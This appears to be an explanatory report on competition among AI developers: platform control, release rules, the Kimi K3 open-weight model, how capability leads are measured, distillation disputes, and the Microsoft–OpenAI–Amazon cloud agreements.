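# AI developers' competition for control of deployment and release rules

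## The claim that AI competition is moving away from benchmarks

Since 2022, the companies that build general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have competed mainly to have the most capable one. They usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and ranking models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time, and a capability lead is how far the best model is ahead of its nearest rivals, measured in scores or months. During 2025 and 2026, some executives and analysts argued that such leads no longer matter much. The strongest version of this claim is that several developers now have models good enough for most paying work, so lasting advantage goes to whoever controls the data that makes a model useful, the channels through which it reaches users, and the rules for releasing it.

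The technology analyst Benedict Evans made an early version of the argument in May 2025, when he told a London conference that models such as GPT and Gemini were becoming interchangeable commodities. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*, concluded that the competition may therefore depend on who can best package, integrate and govern a model inside products. A year later, Microsoft's chief executive made the best-known version of the claim.

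### Nadella's essay and its critics

Satya Nadella posted "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable" on X on 14 June 2026. The post drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. Nadella also published it on his own blog, and climateerinvest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reproduced a long extract. He warns that AI models can absorb what a company's staff know and turn it into a commodity. He argues that every company should build "token capital", AI capability that it owns, alongside the knowledge and judgment of its people. (A token is the fragment of text in which models read, write and are usually priced.) To do this, the company writes private tests of whether a model does its particular work well, trains models on records of that work, and keeps what it learns in a searchable store. The underlying model becomes replaceable,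 and Nadella's test of control is whether a company can switch out the "generalist" model and keep the "company veteran" expertise around it. He predicts that companies that build this system early will have an advantage that is hard to copy, whatever new models can do.

Nadella also writes that "the political economy will simply not tolerate" a few models capturing all the value, and he compares that prospect to the way outsourcing emptied industrial regions.

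In July he followed it with a complaint that customers give AI developers both money and the prompts and corrections from which models learn, while the developers restrict customers from training their own models on the output. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, reported similar complaints that month from Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-software company Palantir, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly.

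The obvious objection is that Microsoft sells the ecosystem. It owns the office software, the developer tools and the cloud through which many companies would build Nadella's loop. Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft had announced its own business models a week earlier under the same slogan, "hill climbing machines". Nadella strengthened the objection in a June interview with the analyst Ben Thompson, Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. Thompson suggested that the deep customisation Nadella was recommending works only with Microsoft's own models. Nadella agreed, but added that customers could tune an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) elsewhere and plug it into Microsoft's products.

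Nadella's position has also moved with Microsoft's interests. In October 2023, when Microsoft had privileged access to OpenAI's technology, he told investors that running every product on "the one model" was an advantage. By early 2026 he was telling them to keep the model separate from the software and data around it. MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's Flip-Flop* compares the two statements and attributes the change to the fact that Microsoft controls the software and data but does not own a frontier model outright.

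Ojha, in *Satya’s Convenient Truth*, discusses Nadella's self-interest at length but still thinks he is probably right, because a business that depends on one outside model has no fallback if the supplier raises the price or withdraws the model. Waters (2026), in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem, Not Just the Model*, makes the more damaging criticism that Nadella's proposal may only move the concentration he warns about elsewhere, since the cloud, the login system and the office suite can become choke points too. Nadella's swap test ought to apply to Microsoft as well, because a company that can change its model in an afternoon but cannot leave its office software is still dependent on a supplier.

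### One request and the companies it passes through

Suppose a manager at an insurance company asks the assistant in the company's office software to read a folder of customer letters and draft replies. The assistant is an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A program around the model, called a "harness", fetches the letters, prompts the model, reads the response and prompts it again.

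Control starts with the office app, where the insurer's administrators decide which letters the agent may open and the app's vendor decides which models it may use. According to Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), one such vendor, Microsoft, charges $99 per employee per month for its E7 bundle, which includes an agent called Copilot Cowork, twice the price of the previous top tier. Nadella told Thompson that usage fees would come on top. He also said that he mostly leaves the choice of model on automatic. That setting matters because the vendor's routing software then picks which developer gets the work.

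Next the request reaches a cloud service, which runs the model on its own machines. Other companies' software uses the model through an API, an interface for sending requests and paying for them. A cloud company can also refuse a customer because it lacks capacity. Nadella said Microsoft was short of capacity and put established customers and its own products first, so it was turning away young AI laboratories that wanted to rent bare processors. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

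The model's developer charges by the token, decides how long to retain the insurer's data, and enforces a usage policy, which sets contractual limits on what customers may do. The developer can also withdraw the model, and a government can block access to it. In mid-2026 the United States blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models, and businesses that had built on them had to consider a second supplier.

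The deployment layer is everything between the trained model and the manager who uses it, including the cloud service, the app and the app's connections to data. The governance layer consists of the rules that determine whether, when, to whom and for what uses a model is released, and the bodies that set those rules. Its release rules cover testing, timing and access. An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of these controls, along with most of the safety conditions that someone might attach to them.

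### Why advantage might move

*Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, gives the fullest economic argument. At least three developers have stayed at the frontier with models that perform alike at similar cost, and routing tools make it easy to switch between them. Such sellers undercut each other until the price approaches the cost of running the model. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that higher volume will not make up for the thin margins. At a 5% profit margin, recovering an estimated $4–8 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure within five years would require $16–32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world output.

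Products higher up are harder to replace. The insurer's agent accumulates saved instructions, indexed documents and a history of past cases, which all add to the switching cost, what a customer loses or must spend to change supplier. Multi-year contracts and staff habits add more. Default placement helps vertically integrated companies, which own several layers. Microsoft and Google, for example, can add an assistant to software the customer already pays for, so that it seems to cost nothing extra.

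Data from use is the least certain of these protections. Nadella treats the transfer of this data as already under way. Narayanan and Kapur describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which customers' data improves the model and the better model attracts more customers. They say this cycle is much discussed but has not yet happened, because businesses have been wary of allowing it. They add that one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start it.

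They also differ from Nadella in expecting the AI developers themselves to move into the upper layers. They see this happening already, since ChatGPT, a finished product, has long brought OpenAI more revenue than its API. If they are right, the companies that make models can keep the value even as it shifts from the bare model to the products built on it.

Release rules can also protect a company. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each called for independent testing of frontier models before release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted an agency with the power to block a model, modelled on the US aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry body that would begin with voluntary reviews, and OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred an international forum that would use access to markets as leverage. Critics cited by Nolan replied that large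 developers already have the lawyers and compliance staff for such reviews, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. The worst case is regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Restricted access to models can also favour some companies, because a trusted partner, an organisation that gets a model before or instead of the general public, has a head start over competitors who must wait.

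A rule that helps established developers may still reduce a real danger, so the commercial benefit alone does not prove regulatory capture. Release rules also do not always favour the company they cover, as when Fable 5 became unavailable to Anthropic's customers.

### Three claims and the rival view

People who say that competition has moved away from benchmarks usually mean some mixture of three things:

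1. Model leads matter less than they did.
2. Companies fight harder over the other layers.
3. Control of those layers decides who wins.

If leads matter less, customers should keep their current model when a rival releases a better one, or trade down to cheaper models without much regret. There are signs of trading down. MBI Deep Dives' *Defending the Enterprise Castle from the Model Layer* quotes figures from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, in which the combined share of tokens going to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% to about 33% in a year. But people who use a routing service are unusually ready to switch, and token share doesn't measure spending. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted in the same article, thinks most of the economic value still goes to the most intelligent models.

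Revenue that rises and falls with relative model quality would count against the claim, and Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 seems to be an example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, links a slowdown in its growth to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. Revenue was still 45% higher than three months before. Mowshowitz also mentions customers' worries about data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so model quality was probably one of several causes.

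The claim that companies fight harder over the other layers is the easiest of the three to support. The relevant evidence is money, contract terms, lawsuits and lobbying, all of which exist. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given more than $100 million to a political group that favours the industry, and groups aligned with an Anthropic-backed rival spent roughly $12 million on a single candidate, who lost. A critic would need to show that these sums merely grew along with the industry, or that they are trivial beside spending on models. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, though that capacity serves customers as well as training. Companies can compete over distribution and capability in the same year, so evidence that they fight over distribution does little to show whether capability leads matter.

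The claim that control decides who wins needs the most proof. It would take a case in which a company with a clearly weaker model kept its customers because it controlled access to them, or one in which a developer with a good model failed because it was shut out. The order of events also matters, because a company with the best model can often use it to bargain for good placement.

Microsoft's own history complicates this claim. It owned GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored, and was early to market with an AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, but it still lost the lead. Nadella told Stratechery that this happened because "Anthropic showed up with a model" and a new way of letting that model work through a task in a loop.

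That episode illustrates the rival view that the best model still wins and the other layers matter only between near-equals. A reader commenting on Ojha's essay argues that if any platform can plug in any model, as Nadella assumes, the platform is replaceable too, and bargaining power returns to whoever has the best model at the moment. The difference in cost also supports this view. An agent's harness takes a computer and a few days to build, while chips and models take billions of dollars, benn writes in *Your agent will be your undoing*. But the same article cites Meta research in which changing only the harness around a fixed model produced a sixfold difference on one benchmark, so a benchmark score does not depend on the model alone.

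Thompson builds on that point, arguing in March 2026 that agents work best when one company develops the model and the harness together, which would send the profits to Anthropic and OpenAI. His evidence was that Microsoft had talked about models being interchangeable but launched Copilot Cowork with only Anthropic's. Nadella told him in June that the product now worked with other models too. Thompson could find no documentation of this, and Microsoft's help page still named only Anthropic's models.

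Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's position largely to its early focus on business customers, a different explanation from having a better model or controlling a choke point. One company's success can be consistent with several of these explanations.

The two camps disagree most sharply about whether near-equality will last. Narayanan and Kapur expect the frontier to stay crowded and consider it highly implausible that one developer will pull far ahead by using AI to build better AI. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to do that, and the company warns investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails. A self-reinforcing lead would undo the price argument and much of the case for looking beyond the model.

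Four questions, put to each case in turn, help to tell these accounts apart:

1. What did someone control? It might be working data, a default position, computing capacity, access to a model, or a rule.
2. Who controlled it: the model's developer, a company between the developer and the user, or a government?
3. What happened to rivals? They may have lost customers, found another route, or won anyway with a better model.
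4. Who ended up setting the safety rule? A test or a limit on use binds only if whoever imposes it holds a gate that the request cannot avoid, and that may not be the party that knows most about the danger.

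## Kimi K3 and how long a capability lead lasts

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched a model called Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Before the launch, estimates that Chinese developers were six to twelve months behind had reassured US policymakers. In April, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The day after K3's launch, Axios declared in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the lead was gone.

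If that was right, K3 should have hurt the American developers badly. Narayanan and Kapur's price argument depends on several sellers having models of about the same quality, and K3 added another such model that anyone would be able to download.

### How close K3 came

Moonshot AI's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. To keep the running cost down, Moonshot split much of the model into 896 "experts", 16 of which process each token. Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* ranks K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

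Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same set of tests on every model and combines the results into an index, agreed with that order. It scored Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and K3 at 57. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, developers preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end coding, the visible part of a website or app. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) added that K3 tied with Sol in Arena's broader text ranking. Moonshot's own choice of 35 benchmarks was less flattering than one might expect: K3 beat Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

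The gap was much wider in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by British and American government institutes, which gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The tests were few and preliminary, and the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have done less.

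K3 was ahead at building web pages, at least in developers' votes, but far behind at breaking into computers, and a single figure for the lead doesn't show that difference.

### What the same job cost

The launch coverage stressed price, and K3 was cheaper than Anthropic's models but much more expensive than Moonshot's earlier ones. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, whereas K2.6, the previous version, cost $4 per million output tokens.

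The index itself makes a convenient fixed job. K3 wrote about 132 million tokens to get through all the tests, as Artificial Analysis recorded, and K2.6 wrote about 166 million. At list price the output comes to roughly $1,980 for K3 and $664 for K2.6. The price per token rose almost fourfold but the bill only tripled, because the newer model needed fewer words. (This leaves out the cost of the input.)

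For the same reason, cost per task is a better guide than list price when comparing developers. These are Artificial Analysis's figures from July 2026, with the cost of 10,000 such tasks worked out from them:

| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per task | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $2.75 | $27,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 | $1.04 | $10,400 |
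| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 57 | $0.94 | $9,400 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 54 | $0.31 | $3,100 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 51 | $0.32 | $3,200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 44 | $0.04 | $400 |

K3 cost about a third as much as Fable 5, but OpenAI's model was nearly as cheap as K3 and scored higher. Grok 4.5 scored three points lower than K3 and cost a third as much as K3. American companies were therefore putting at least as much pressure on Anthropic's prices as Moonshot was. K3 did worse in a later comparison, though that one used a newer version of the index. With both models at their lowest reasoning settings, Sol cost $0.26 per task and K3 cost $1.15, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*.

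Once Moonshot released the weights, a customer with its own machines could avoid Moonshot's prices by running K3 itself. But even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most companies would have to rent K3 from a cloud service.

### Measuring a lead in points and in months

K3 is one model, and a lead can change from month to month. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers a longer period, using Arena's ratings. In March 2026 the top four developers were Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481, a spread of 22 points, down from about 97 in the previous year's report.

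Arena uses a chess-style rating scale, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. By the standard formula, a 22-point gap means that voters prefer the higher-rated model 53% of the time, and a 97-point gap means they prefer it 64% of the time. Stanford also gives gaps as percentages, such as a US lead of 2.7% over China, but these percentages mean little because the scale has no natural zero. That lead is 39 points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of votes.

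Stanford says only that US and Chinese models traded first place "multiple times" after early 2025. The one case it details is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's R1 model was still five points behind OpenAI's o1 in February 2025. The turnover is clearer among American developers. OpenAI had the top US model that February, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached first place after its release in March, and Anthropic led a year later.

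Votes measure which answer people prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer. A voter who asks an easy question may also see no difference between two models that would differ greatly on a hard one. Stanford also cites research suggesting that developers can raise a model's rank by tuning it to the site.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must exceed the closed model's, rather than fall within the margin of error. The four-month figure seems to understate the lag, because the average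 gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Epoch gives two more reasons the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot use in training, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

A lag of this kind also measures the age of the matched model, and it is easily misread as the time needed to catch the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 was already nine points above both.

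*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. It finds that with each new era, the time open models took to match the first closed model of the new kind halved. Epoch's figures instead show the average lag growing, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

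The two findings are compatible. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to match a fixed target, the model that opened each era, while Epoch measures them against a target that keeps moving. Followers may be getting faster at copying a breakthrough while the leader uses the same months to improve on it. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose each era's models and tests partly by taste, and three eras are very few data points for a trend.

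### Why old tests make models look alike

When most models can answer most of a test's questions, their scores cluster near the top even if their abilities differ. In an example from Stanford's chapter, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one percentage point apart on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten possible answers per question. By early 2026, MMLU-Pro was also becoming less useful for telling the top models apart, with the best 15 within just over four points of each other.

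SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software projects, stopped being useful even faster. The best score rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI said the test had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Faulty checks narrow the gap between models' scores. If a tenth of a test's problems reject every correct answer, a model that fails 2% of the sound problems scores about 88%, and one that fails 6% scores about 85%. The two look almost equal, although the second fails three times as many sound problems. Leaked problems reward the developer that trained hardest on public tests, which favours the followers if Epoch is right about private benchmarks.

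The gaps between developers are wider on newer tests. In July 2026, six developers, including Meta, were within about nine points of each other on Artificial Analysis's index. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. These scores don't show that Meta fell 12 points further behind in four months. An older Meta model had scored 51 in July, so the scale must have changed as Artificial Analysis replaced some of its tests. Muse Wonder is also not Meta's strongest version. Even so, a 21-point spread among large, well-funded American companies is hard to reconcile with the idea that frontier models have become interchangeable. It is safer to say that several developers are close to the top than that everyone has caught up, and Narayanan and Kapur's argument depends only on the first claim.

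### Whether buyers follow price, quality or habit

Usage figures from OpenRouter, the routing service, suggest that price matters a great deal. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Chinese models rose from under 2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 to more than 50% by June 2026, before K3 existed. The best open-weight model that June, GLM-5.2, was well below the leaders, so these customers had switched to cheaper models that were good enough for them before China caught up.

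But OpenRouter's users are more willing than most to switch models, and the cheap models' share of their spending may be far smaller than their share of tokens. At the July prices, a customer who gave DeepSeek's model 50 tasks for every one it gave Fable 5 would still have spent more on Fable 5.

Cloutier and colleagues also cite a figure from Fireworks, a company that hosts open models for others. Fireworks handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison excludes ChatGPT and uses a summer figure for Fireworks but a spring one for OpenAI, in a market that was growing quickly.

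Revenue suggests the opposite. In the same article, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. SemiAnalysis has a product to promote, since it sells a financial model of these companies, but Anthropic's own filing confirms that sales were growing fast, with a 45% rise in the third quarter. Anthropic's customers spent more even though K3, which came out two weeks into that quarter, was within three index points and cost a third as much per task.

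That could be because they thought Fable 5 was worth the difference, or because of habit and switching costs. Token counts and revenue can't distinguish between these explanations. Mowshowitz linked a slowdown in growth to a period when OpenAI's models compared better, which hints that quality has some effect, since habit alone would not make growth track the rankings. Data on what the same customers bought before and after a rival's release would do more to distinguish the explanations.

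It may also be too early to see the effect. Cloutier and colleagues argue that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in 2025, but that K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic built its business on.

### How followers catch up

The cheapest way for a developer to catch up is to read what its competitors publish. DeepSeek published GRPO, the training method behind R1, in which a model produces a group of answers to the same problem and the answers are scored against fixed rules. This removes the need for human-labelled data and for a second model to act as judge. Moonshot also published a technical report with K3's weights, along with some of its training software, including a system for running large numbers of agents in sealed-off practice environments, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*. The release made it easier for other open developers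 to close any lead Moonshot had over them.

Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change employers. Cloutier and colleagues mention the "Mistral exodus", when researchers left Meta's AI laboratory for what became the French company Mistral. Open models, including Mistral's Mixtral and Meta's Llama 3.1, narrowed the gap with the best closed models from 174 Arena points in May 2023 to 7 by August 2024. Llama 3.1 came from Meta itself, so the departures explain only part of the narrowing.

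The most disputed route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks that competitor's terms. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused groups, most of them based in China, of using networks of proxy accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale.

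On 22 July he named Moonshot, saying the company had distilled Fable for K3 using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on models built from stolen technology, according to Quartz (2026). China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to a summary by Georgetown's CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

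Outsiders cannot easily check the accusation, because Kratsios relied on information that the government holds. The Decoder thinks K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. If Moonshot copied a model that refuses most hacking requests, K3 would have had few hacking examples to learn from. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into web design. The dates also limit how much distillation can explain. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in mid-July, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stage of training. Even with those answers, it had to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

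### What slows them down

Computing power is the main obstacle. Moonshot said that it developed K3 with limited computing resources, and that a set of technical changes gave K3 about 2.5 times as much capability per unit of computing as its earlier K2 models. Kratsios, speaking for the US government, alleged that Moonshot also got round American export controls by using servers in Thailand with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips (Park, 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*).

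Export controls had focused on where chips go, so a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that never entered China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas computing power. If that is accurate, the rule could do more to protect an American lead than any single model release, because it would slow Moonshot even if American developers progressed no faster.

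Secrecy helps the leaders as well. A competitor cannot train on the answers of a model it cannot access, so a developer delays copying for as long as it keeps its strongest model to itself or to trusted partners. Secrecy also keeps the model out of public rankings, so the measured lead is smaller than the real one.

### The fight over open weights

Eight days after K3's launch, 25 companies and organisations published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the US government to support open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend and Anthropic did not. By early August the letter had 235 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets it as an attempt to prevent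 a ban or limits on safety grounds. That fear was reasonable after what the government had just done to Fable 5.

The signatories' commercial motives are obvious. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains buyers when more organisations run their own. Microsoft rents out the machines that run models, and Nadella's advice to treat models as replaceable works better if there are good open ones to swap in. Replit and Perplexity, two other signatories, build products on models that they would otherwise have to buy from their competitors. Arena, whose rankings gave K3 its best headline, also signed.

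OpenAI and Google mostly sell closed models, but each also publishes smaller open ones, so they risked little by signing the letter. Anthropic had more to lose because K3 was priced to compete with its products, and the company had already accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of copying its models through millions of exchanges. Raffi Krikorian, technology chief at Mozilla, which also signed the letter, told Axios on launch day that American AI companies would hardly lobby Washington against open weights unless they saw a serious competitor.

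Distillation was awkward for the coalition because many open models depend on it. The letter from Microsoft and its co-signatories defends the technique and asks for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying. The White House took nearly the same position that week, backing open models and "legitimate" distillation while accusing Moonshot of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). David Sacks cited K3 to argue that safety rules would hold American developers back while the rest of the world ignored them, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). K3 is weaker evidence for this than Sacks suggests, because it was still behind and may have relied on American models and chips to get that close.

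On security, the letter argues that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed. Thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. An open model at least lets independent researchers inspect it. This is a fair point about finding faults, but inspection does little to stop criminals from misusing a model that works properly.

The case against publishing weights is that nobody can recall them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks in the British and American tests, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove them. In October, Epoch's researchers showed that GLM-5.3, a slightly later open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, as summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The fixes were already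 public but had not yet been delivered to users.

The length of the lead matters for security as well as market share. UK AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, down from six to ten in its earlier measurements. When a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, defenders have roughly that long to repair their systems before a similar ability is free to download. Companies with closed models can use the time to limit access and watch for misuse. After that, each person who runs an open model decides what it may do. Moonshot's licence sets some terms for K3, but neither Moonshot nor the US government can switch off a copy whose user breaks them.

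## Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon: selling models through the cloud

A developer that keeps its weights private has to run the model for every customer, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns enough data centres to do so. Both rent computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also resell the developers' models to their own cloud customers and build competing models.

Microsoft had the strictest of these arrangements. Its cloud, Azure, for years had the exclusive right to run OpenAI's API for most customers. OpenAI reaffirmed that right in October 2025, and Microsoft gave it up six months later.

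### The October 2025 agreement

The two companies signed the agreement as OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's stake in the new company was about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%.

Microsoft controlled sales through two exclusive rights. Only Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and only Azure could offer OpenAI's API. Both rights would last until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most work as well as people can. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim, so OpenAI could not end Microsoft's exclusivity just by making an announcement. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a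 share of its revenue until the panel verified that it had reached AGI.

Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided, though any model built after AGI would be subject to unspecified "safety guardrails". Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

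OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's computing contracts ahead of other suppliers. OpenAI could now sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, release some open-weight models, and develop products with other companies. Jointly developed APIs had to run on Azure, but other joint products could run anywhere. Four months later, OpenAI and Amazon tested this distinction between APIs and other products.

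### Amazon's deal and the dispute over agents

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, $15 billion at first and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, AWS, and agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. If spread evenly, the added spending would equal Amazon's full investment after four years. Constellation Research's *Amazon, OpenAI forge multi-faceted partnership* also suggested that Amazon may recover its investment through OpenAI's use of Trainium.

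The investment also ties OpenAI to Amazon's cloud. If the cloud partnership ends, Amazon's commitment to invest the remaining $35 billion ends too, according to the article *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, which discloses that Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board.

AWS became the only outside cloud that could distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of agents. OpenAI and AWS also planned a "stateful runtime environment" on Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models. The word "stateful" mattered because Azure was still the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with Microsoft the same day.

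In a stateless call, the customer's software sends everything the model needs, and the server keeps nothing for the next call. An agent that works on an insurance claim for three weeks also needs a service to store the claim's history, the agent's connections to other software and its permissions. Amazon could provide that storage. But each step still required a call to an OpenAI model, and Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that any stateless calls resulting from the Amazon partnership would run on Azure. It was therefore unclear whether Amazon was getting a new kind of product or an API with added storage.

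The day's two announcements were also hard to reconcile on Frontier. OpenAI and Microsoft said Azure would continue to host it, while OpenAI and Amazon said AWS's Trainium chips would support demand for it.

In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI over their cloud deal. Microsoft executives thought the plan was unworkable and would break the spirit of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, if not the letter, according to a Reuters summary of the report (Tanna, 2026, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*). Microsoft and OpenAI changed the contract instead, and the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted at the time that Microsoft had never taken legal action.

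### What Microsoft gave up and what it kept

Microsoft (2026) published the new terms on 27 April, and OpenAI posted the same text. The main changes were these:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell its API | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, with new products on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
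| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

Quartz (2026) presented the change as the end of the dispute over Amazon. OpenAI's models appeared on AWS in a limited preview the next day. Azure's right to get new products "first" may therefore be worth little, because the companies did not say how long other clouds must wait.

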